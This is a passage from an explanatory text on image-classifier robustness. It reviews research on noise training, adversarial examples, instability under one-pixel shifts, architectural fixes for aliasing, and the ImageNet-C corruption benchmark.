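Adding noise during training did not reduce the share of pictures that a chosen perturbation could flip. At the highest noise level, the perturbations had to be somewhat larger, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect of lower accuracy. Pictures close to the boundary need the smallest perturbations to flip, and if the network gets them wrong before any perturbation, they drop out of the average perturbation size.

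The flat-boundary calculation gives a rough idea of the most that training on noise could achieve. Suppose the trained network fails on only about one noisy copy in a thousand. The boundary must then be about three standard deviations of the noise away from the original image. Noise spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the distance is about 0.054. A chosen perturbation within the same limit can have an l2 norm of 1.74, about 32 times as much. This is consistent with the results of Robey and colleagues, whose noise-trained network withstood most random perturbations but almost no chosen ones.

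### What 2,000 passed tests prove

Random tests can put an upper limit on how often noise changes a classifier's answer for a picture. If a fraction p of a given kind of noise changes the answer, the chance that N independent draws all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)^N. When p is 3/N, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So if a picture passes N tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that noise is below about 3/N. After 2,000 passed tests, the limit is 0.15%.

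More than 95% of the vulnerable cats and aeroplanes passed all 2,000 tests at five times the size. The conclusion about their failure rate is sound, but each of these pictures had a known failure at a fifth of the distance. More tests would not settle the matter either. With a flat boundary, one would need over 10²⁷ draws to expect a single failure, and at a billion draws per second that would take more than 100 billion years. (One method of proof does use random noise, but it replaces the network with a vote over many noisy copies.)

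The limit of 3/N also holds only for the noise tested. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network with noise and tested it on photographs with very strong noise. The network got 57% right when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on a published set with the same kind and level of noise, which its makers had saved as compressed JPEG files. The two versions are hard to tell apart by eye.

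### Errors in noise as a warning

Ford and colleagues use the same geometry to reach a more favourable view of noise tests. If the boundary is flat, and noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, then the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% in noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture. On CIFAR-10 this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the noisy pictures are about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. On this view, an unremarkable error rate in noise is enough to explain adversarial examples, without a strange boundary.

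The disagreement with Sutton and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because strong enough noise can reveal a nearby boundary that weaker noise misses. If the boundary is flat, noise causes errors 1% of the time when it is about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times that distance.

To check the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test picture had a 1% error rate, then searched for the picture's nearest error with many small gradient steps. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for most pictures. The mismatch was largest for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. Individual pictures can also differ a lot from the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy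 copies as "miniature poodle", which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

One part of their argument doesn't depend on a flat boundary. It uses a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For a given error rate below one half, no boundary keeps the errors farther from a typical noisy picture than a flat one does. This holds for every classifier, but it concerns distances from the noisy pictures, not from the original.

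Ford and colleagues also found that training with noise moderately improved resistance to small chosen perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Their noise was much stronger than 8/255, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, so by the rough calculation above, the gain could be larger. But a network gets the full gain only if it classifies noisy pictures nearly perfectly. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

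They recommend noise as a quick check on proposed defences. Several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks later broke had also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images, so this check would have exposed them early. But the check can also make a useful defence look bad. One adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy on noisy images was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

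### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorems go further and say that every classifier must have adversarial examples, however one trains it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat the possible pictures as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. In many dimensions, if a set fills half of the cube, nearly every point outside it is a short step away. Now take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The chance that a picture from this class is either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of being misclassified is at least

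1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The number U measures how tightly the class's pictures cluster. It is their highest density anywhere in the cube, divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the whole cube. If cats were spread evenly over half of all possible pictures, U would be 2, and a change with an l2 norm of 1 would be enough to fool the classifier on at least 99.94% of them.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to cats for a change of norm 1. At that size, the formula is informative only if U is below about 3,400, which would require cats to make up at least one in 3,400 of all possible pictures, and they fill a far smaller part of the cube than that.

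Shafahi and colleagues discuss this escape themselves and prove that enlarging the digits doesn't change the fundamental limit relative to the size of the picture, which extends Tanay and Griffin's finding for linear classifiers. When they compared enlarged MNIST digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 values), the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the pictures, the norm and the budget, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures.

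People classify photographs and are very hard to fool with small changes, which is strong evidence that the theorems don't rule out a robust classifier for photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) scale all pictures to fit in a ball of radius 1 and prove that a classifier can be robust to changes of size ε only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a region whose volume shrinks like e^(−nε). With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 10⁻¹³³. If the classes occupy small regions that are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof gives no general method for finding it.

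This suggests that the cause lies in the networks and their training rather than in the pictures. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class has a far higher dimension than the set of natural pictures that people would put there. Such a network confidently answers "cat" across a vast region of possible pictures that contains no real pictures of cats. The network's design may also contribute. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several kinds of image network have adversarial examples even when their weights are random, before any training.

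### Newer kinds of augmentation

Newer methods of altering the training pictures often raise accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than noise does. *MixUp* blends two pictures and their labels, and *Manifold MixUp* does the same with the numbers inside the network. *CutMix* pastes a piece of one picture into another, while *CutOut* blanks out a piece. Several papers had reported that these methods also make networks harder to fool, but their tests combined the methods with classical alterations such as flips and rotations.

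In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and varied the share of altered pictures from 10% to 100%. Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made the networks considerably easier to fool than no augmentation did, and CutOut made them slightly easier to fool. Manifold MixUp and CutMix also improved accuracy on clean pictures, so someone who tested only on those would have seen the improvement and missed the added vulnerability.

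A classical mixture of flips, rotations and colour changes made the networks harder to fool, and adding it to the newer methods more than offset the harm they did. But the attacks were very weak, with a budget of 1/255 in the l-infinity norm or 0.1 in the l2 norm. The common l-infinity budget is eight times as large, so the gain may not hold against attacks of that size.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured how often each network changed its answer at random points a fixed distance from a picture. On CIFAR-10, the answer changed at about 1% of these points or fewer, even for networks that got most pictures wrong under attack. The networks that changed their answers more often at random points also tended to be easier to fool. A random test can therefore help rank networks, but a low failure rate doesn't show that a network is safe from an attack that searches for a change that fools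 it.

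## Shifting a picture by one pixel

Random noise rarely changes a classifier's answer unless it is strong enough for people to notice. Shifting a picture by a single pixel changes the answer much more often, although people can't tell the two versions apart. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often this happens. They gave each picture one small change, chosen without regard to the network.

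They used 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and six ready-made networks. Most such networks expect a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so a photograph of another size has to fit into that frame somehow. Azulay and Weiss tried four procedures:

- Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to fill the frame. Then move the square by one pixel diagonally and repeat.
- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side measures 100 pixels and put it in a random place on a black frame. Then move it by one pixel.
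- Do the same, but fill the rest of the frame with colours blended from the photograph's edges.
- Leave the small photograph in place on the black frame and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

With some of these procedures, the answer changed for almost 30% of the photographs. The rate was lower under the crop procedure, which is also how people usually prepare training pictures. It was 5% to 14%, depending on the network, compared with 11% to 29% when a small photograph was moved on a black frame. Azulay and Weiss also measured the probability of the original top label, to check that the networks weren't just switching between two almost tied labels. Under the crop procedure, that probability changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, counting the photographs whose answers stayed the same.

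A one-pixel shift can be a large change in either norm, so the shift and the noise it is compared with are not equal in size. But nobody has to construct such a shift, because it happens whenever a camera moves slightly.

### Keeping every second position

All six networks are *convolutional*. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, which produces a map of how strongly each spot in the picture matches the filter. If the picture moves by one pixel, the map moves by one pixel too. Many networks then average each map over all its positions before calculating the scores, and the average doesn't depend on where the matches are. The answer should therefore stay the same, and researchers long assumed that it did.

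This argument does not account for *subsampling*. Most networks discard part of each map to save computation. A layer with a *stride* of 2, for example, keeps every second position in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the values.

Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre. Along a row of seven positions, its responses might be 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the dog moves one pixel to the left, they become 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. Both rows add up to 1. If the classifier then keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the first row becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second becomes 0 1 0 0. The sums are now 0 and 1, because the first row has lost its response to the eye.

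Engineers who work with sound and images call this problem *aliasing*. Samples at regular intervals can represent a pattern faithfully only if there are at least two for every cycle of its finest ripple. With fewer, the result depends on where the sampling grid falls. The standard fix is to blur the pattern before sampling, which removes the finest detail. Azulay and Weiss used the same seven numbers to show why this isn't enough in a neural network. Their blur spreads each value over five positions with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

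| Step | Original | Sum | Shifted by one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Blurring works up to the third row, where the sums still agree. The last row represents the fixed function that each unit applies to its input, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and, together with an added constant, acts as a threshold. A standard ReLU would also subtract the 5, leaving 1 instead of 6, but the sums would still differ. A threshold can also make the sums differ after a mathematically perfect blur. After sampling, the largest value is 1 for one position of the eye and about 0.64 for the other, so a threshold between them keeps the 1 and deletes the 0.64.

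In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed adding blurring before every subsampling step in existing networks. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks of this kind, shifting a small photograph by one pixel on a black frame still changed about 15% of the answers.

Azulay and Weiss also measured where in a network the stability disappears. They trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers and found that those using early layers changed their answers less than 5% of the time, with the rate rising with depth. Successive strides multiply, and they put the total for InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, at 60. Only shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically are then sure to leave the answer unchanged, which is one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same periodic pattern on a smaller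 scale. Shifts disturbed the accuracy of modified VGG networks, but it recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, such as two pixels.

Many newer classifiers are *vision transformers*. They first cut the picture into separate square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which amounts to a single step with a stride of 16. Moving the picture by one pixel slightly changes the contents of every patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a source of aliasing in its own right. It proposes running the unchanged model with the grid in several positions and averaging the results, though each extra run adds computation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures, and links answers that change after a shift to misalignment with the patch grid rather than to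 a large distortion of the picture.

### What random crops teach

Subsampling explains why a network isn't automatically stable under shifts, but training could still make it stable. The six networks had trained on random crops, so the same photograph could appear in slightly different positions. A network can learn filters with broad, smooth responses, which subsampling distorts much less.

Azulay and Weiss argue that random crops teach stability mainly for pictures that resemble the training photographs, because the training loss doesn't reward stability on other pictures. This limits what the crops can teach, because people don't take photographs at random. Azulay and Weiss marked the positions of the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. They also tested the other categories and concluded that the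 whole dataset is heavily biased in where objects appear and how large they are, which they call the *photographer's bias*.

If they are right, the classifier's answer should be less stable for an unusual photograph than for a typical one. They measured how typical a test photograph is by its average similarity to the ten closest training photographs, comparing the numbers in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. For the most typical photographs, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer. For the least typical, such as one of a distant dog among other objects, it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time. These tests used the crop procedure, so black borders can't be the reason.

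Another possible explanation is that a network is usually less confident about unusual photographs, and an answer that only narrowly beats the alternatives changes more easily, whatever the cause. Azulay and Weiss checked this by sorting the photographs by a network's confidence. Confidence also predicted which answers would change, but apparently less well than typicality did.

They found a similar pattern when they varied the size of the photograph on the black frame. When the photograph was close to the full 224 pixels, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of the answers. At 100 pixels, it altered about 30% for the newer networks. Some of this difference may arise because one pixel is more than twice as large a share of the smaller photograph's width.

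Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on pictures randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They tested all three on pictures of many sizes. Each kind of augmentation made the network more stable mainly within the range of alterations it had trained on. Neither augmented network showed any sign of having learned a general rule that position doesn't matter.

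Later experiments with other kinds of unfamiliar pictures gave similar results. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on shifted copies. A random shift of up to three pixels left the network's answer unchanged for 97.8% of the test pictures, but for only 84.9% of the same pictures flipped top to bottom. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, used photographs damaged by noise, blur and the like. As the damage got worse, the share of a network's accuracy lost to the most harmful small shift rose from about 5% to as much as 23%.

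### The worst rotation and shift

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect of a single arbitrary change. A year earlier, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had looked for the worst change within a set. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. For each picture they tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

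They compared three ways of training. The first was ordinary training, which already included random crops. The second used randomly rotated and shifted copies. For the third, they made ten such copies of a picture each time they used it and trained on the copy with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training.

| Training | Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
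|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Random copies | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten copies | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random copies | ImageNet | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten copies | ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training on randomly altered copies almost removed the loss of accuracy from a random change. When someone picked the angle and shift to fool the network, this training raised accuracy from 3% to 59%, still well below the 91% it reached on randomly altered pictures.

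On ImageNet the worst-case figure barely changed, which understates the benefit of augmentation. Augmentation also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points, leaving fewer correct answers to preserve. Of the photographs that each network originally classified correctly, 41% were still classified correctly under every combination after ordinary training, compared with 50% after augmentation.

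Rotating and shifting a picture can fool a network even when no part of the picture is pushed out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, and the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

They also found that the usual way of searching for adversarial examples works badly here. Two hundred steps along the gradient reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy only to 63%, while trying ten random combinations of angle and position reduced it to 48%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position change, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on one of them. Testing with the gradient search alone would have put the network's worst-case accuracy at twice the true figure for the grid.

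Engstrom and colleagues got their best results by combining worst-of-ten training with a vote, in which the network classifies several randomly altered copies of the picture and returns the most common answer. This raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### Models trained on far more pictures

The photographer's bias might matter less if the training set were large and varied enough. Shifman and Weiss tested this with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of pictures without labels. They imitated the shifts of a real camera, where a column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new one enters on the other, by moving a frame of 224 by 224 pixels within a photograph of 256 by 256. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays inside the frame wherever the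 frame moves.

Their main result is that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the models' output for about 40% of the photographs. Both models turn a picture into a list of numbers rather than a label, and other programs can use this list for tasks such as finding similar pictures. Shifman and Weiss compared each photograph's list with those of 1,300 stored pictures from the same class and checked whether the nearest one stayed the same after the shift. The table gives the share of photographs for which the nearest picture changed, and includes an ordinary ResNet50 for comparison.

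| What changed after a one-pixel shift | ResNet50 | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored picture, worst shift | 53.7% | 43.0% | 37.6% |
| Nearest stored picture, random shift | 24.0% | 18.0% | 15.2% |
| Class label, worst shift | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| Class label, random shift | 5.5% | 5.6% | 2.4% |

The nearest-picture test is very strict. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally close to a new one, so a tiny change in the numbers can put a different photograph first. That matters to someone who relies on the search results, but it doesn't mean the model has stopped recognising a golf ball. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only about one photograph in 42.

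Larger models have become more stable, though the size of the training set may not be the reason. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet in the ordinary way, changed its label for 5.7% of photographs under the worst one-pixel shift, slightly fewer than DINOv2. Larger shifts do more harm. For 16% of photographs with DINOv2 and 35% with OpenCLIP, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changes the label.

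Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) report that an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 pictures with eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. Pixels that left on one side re-entered on the other. A single shift changed the answer in 8% of cases for GPT-4o and 7% for Gemini. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini.

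Both models are now old, and the questions came from a set designed to be hard, on which each model was right about 82% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the instability helps predict whether an answer is right. When none of 27 harmless alterations of the picture changed Qwen's answer, the answer was right 88% of the time, compared with 79% overall.

### Building stability into the network

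If subsampling causes the problem, one solution is to leave it out. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without it on CIFAR-10. The network was about 80% accurate, much like a similar one with subsampling, and one-pixel shifts on a black background never changed its output, even for pictures of sizes it had never trained on. This stability comes from the network's design and needs no augmentation. But leaving out subsampling takes too much computation for large photographs. A typical network for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels halves the width and height five times, which leaves 49 positions in its last layers instead of the 50,176 it would have without subsampling.

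Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to keep the savings. With a stride of 2, a layer can keep either the odd or the even positions along each dimension, which gives four possible sets in a picture. Ordinary networks always keep the same set. Their layer compares all four and keeps the one whose values have the largest l2 norm. In the dog's eye example, it keeps the even positions before the shift and the odd ones after it, so it keeps the 1 both times. A shift only changes which positions hold each set of values, so the network ends up with the same values.

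This makes the answer exactly the same after any whole-pixel shift, except in rare ties between two sets, as long as pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. It holds even before training, when the weights are still random. On ImageNet, the share of unchanged answers for a ResNet-18 network rose from 80.4% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule for choosing a set with one that the network learns, and the same guarantee holds.

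But a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. When Michaeli and colleagues moved photographs by half a pixel, a network with Chaman and Dokmanić's layers kept 93.2% of its answers, only slightly more than the 92.0% an ordinary network kept. They therefore removed aliasing itself. Blurring had failed in the seven-number example because a sharp threshold creates more fine detail than any finite grid can capture. Squaring a value at most doubles the highest frequency, so a finer grid can capture the result. They therefore replaced the usual function in each unit with a quadratic one, calculated it on a finer grid, blurred the result perfectly and returned to the original grid.

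The resulting network kept 100% of its answers under both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. Its accuracy on unshifted ImageNet photographs was 81.0%, about one point below the ordinary network's. Under the worst half-pixel shift, its accuracy stayed at 81.0%, while the ordinary network's fell to 73.7%. Training took 418 hours instead of 84. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) built a similar vision transformer, which kept more than 99% of its answers. They gave up exactness because quadratic functions reduced the transformer's accuracy too much. Training still took 487 hours instead of 69.

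All these guarantees assume that the picture wraps around, which is realistic for a panoramic camera or an object on a plain background but not for most photographs. When a real camera moves, new pixels enter the picture, and Michaeli and colleagues note that no network can guarantee its answer if the object may leave the frame. Their design still helps. When Shifman and Weiss tested it with realistic one-pixel shifts, the worst shift changed the network's label for 2.7% of photographs and the stored picture it found nearest for about 10%.

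### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss changed the network's input rather than the network. Their method looks at every window of 140 by 140 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, scores each one using only its pixels, and passes the window with the highest score to the network. After the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the same windows are still in the picture. If the same window still has the highest score, the network receives the same pixels and must give the same answer.

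The scoring rule doesn't have to find the object. One of their rules multiplies the window by a fixed filter of random numbers. The theorem only requires that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any window. If the picture is n pixels wide, the window k pixels wide and the largest allowed shift Δ pixels, then the chance that someone can change the answer by choosing a shift is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

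The proof is based on the number of windows that the shifted versions of a picture share. For a one-pixel shift, the versions contain 87 × 87 = 7,569 different windows in total, and 83 × 83 = 6,889 of these appear in every version. The winning window is therefore a shared one 91% of the time, so the attacker can succeed for at most 9% of pictures.

This guarantee is weaker than the proofs for pixel perturbations, which cover a particular picture. It limits the share of pictures that can fail but doesn't identify which ones, and it relies on the assumption of equal chances, which a real scoring rule meets only approximately. But it holds for any network, however large. The measured results were better than the limit because a good network often gives the same label to two different windows. The table shows the results with the random filter. ConvNeXt-T is a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L.

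| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with crop selection | Label changed by worst one-pixel shift | The same with crop selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.1% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 73.3% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 14.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy falls by about one and a half points for the two models trained on huge collections and by about five for the two trained on ImageNet alone, because the network receives only part of the picture. Larger windows would reduce the loss, but fewer of them would be shared. Shifman and Weiss would expect 224-pixel windows in a 256-pixel picture to lose no accuracy compared with the usual way of preparing ImageNet photographs, but by the formula the guarantee would then cover only 78% of pictures.

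If the picture wraps around, every shifted version contains the same windows, and the guarantee covers all pictures and all whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% here without retraining. For realistic shifts, the guarantee with the 140-pixel window covers 75% of pictures for shifts of up to three pixels and 42% for shifts of up to nine. At nine pixels, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label for 10% of photographs with crop selection and 16% without it.

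## Training on one distortion and testing on another

When Azulay and Weiss trained networks on shifted and resized pictures, the networks became more stable mainly within the range of alterations they had trained on. A harder test is to train on one kind of alteration and test on another. Cameras, weather and file formats produce more sorts of noise, blur and haze than anyone can list in advance, so augmentation would be far more useful if training on some of them helped with the rest. Researchers call such alterations *corruptions* when nobody chose them to fool a particular network.

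People are good at recognising objects under unfamiliar distortions. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, point out that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. They measured this ability in a laboratory, using twelve kinds of distortion. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise meant to cut short further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, such as "dog", "chair" or "truck". Across the twelve experiments, with three to six people in each, participants gave 82,880 answers.

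ImageNet's 1,000 labels are too specific for such a test, since few people can name a hundred breeds of dog. So the group sorted some of the labels into the 16 everyday classes and added up a network's probabilities for all the labels in each class. Random guessing among the 16 classes would be correct 6.25% of the time.

Three off-the-shelf networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on noisy, blurred or rotated ones. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture "bottle".

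The group then trained new networks from scratch, one for each distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the networks' design could cope with heavy distortion.

This training sometimes helped slightly on other distortions and sometimes did harm. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people.

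Training on more distortions didn't solve this. Two more networks were each trained on eight distortions, leaving out only one of the two kinds of noise, and learned all eight well. On the noise they hadn't trained on, they scored 11% to 14%. A network that had trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them.

### A standard test with fifteen corruptions

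Results like these are hard to compare when every group invents its own distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore made a fixed test set called ImageNet-C. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
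- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness;
- changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its *corruption error* is

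CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of a network's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. For fog, a ResNet-50 network misclassifies 54.2% of photographs, averaged over the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*). ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is therefore 54.2/81.9, or 66%. Its mCE is about 77%, while AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

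A network may have a lower mCE only because it was more accurate to begin with, not because it copes better with corruption. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of unaltered photographs wrong and about 61% of corrupted ones, a rise of 37 percentage points. AlexNet gets 43.5% and 79% wrong, a rise of 35 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative score that compares these rises, and the newer ResNet networks did no better on it than AlexNet.

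ImageNet-C measures a network's average accuracy on a fixed list of 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the list to represent corruptions absent from a network's training, so they discouraged training on those 15 and asked anyone who did to report it. They allowed training on other distortions, including uniform noise.

### Milder noise, better results

Rusak and colleagues used this test to challenge the finding that noise training doesn't carry over. They continued training a ready-made ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal. A standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

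Part of the gain is unsurprising because three of the 15 corruptions are noise. On the other 12, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These corruptions had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 34 points, so training on noise recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

Rusak and colleagues explain the different results partly by the "vastly higher noise severities" in the earlier study. Geirhos and colleagues drew the noise from a range of up to ±0.9, which has a standard deviation of 0.52, ignoring the clipping of values outside the permitted range. But they had first reduced the contrast of the pictures to 30%, so the noise was equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.73 at full contrast. This is more than three times the value that worked best for Rusak and colleagues. After the same adjustment, three of the eight noise levels in the earlier study exceeded that best value.

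The studies also trained their networks differently. Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights and trained their single-noise networks only on grey, low-contrast pictures. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that could already classify photographs and left half the pictures clean. Training from scratch worked less well for them. They compared noise strengths on ImageNet-C itself, which may slightly inflate the result for the best one.

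The results for impulse noise are the most relevant to the dispute because impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on it from 24% to 57%, so training on one noise can improve accuracy on another, at least at moderate strength. The 2018 result still holds under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that networks merely memorise the exact noise they have seen.

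Rusak and colleagues then searched for more harmful noise. They trained a second, small network to produce noise that fooled the classifier as often as possible, while the classifier learned to resist it. The small network had to treat all pixels independently, or nearly so, which prevented it from drawing a pattern that fit a particular photograph. This training made the classifier much harder to fool with noise. The typical l2 norm of Gaussian noise needed to change an answer was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after plain noise training and 137 after this adversarial noise training. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, however, the two versions of the method reached 47.7% and 47.0%, about the same as plain noise training.

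### Why noise training can make fog worse

Training on noise helps with some distortions more than others. The table shows results from two studies, one on ImageNet and one on a version of CIFAR-10 with similar corruptions. Accuracy is averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained with noise | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
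| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 27% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 24% | 57% |
| Frosted glass blur | 57% | 80% | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 45% | 55% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 39% | 43% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 68% | 68% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 46% | 44% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 39% | 39% |

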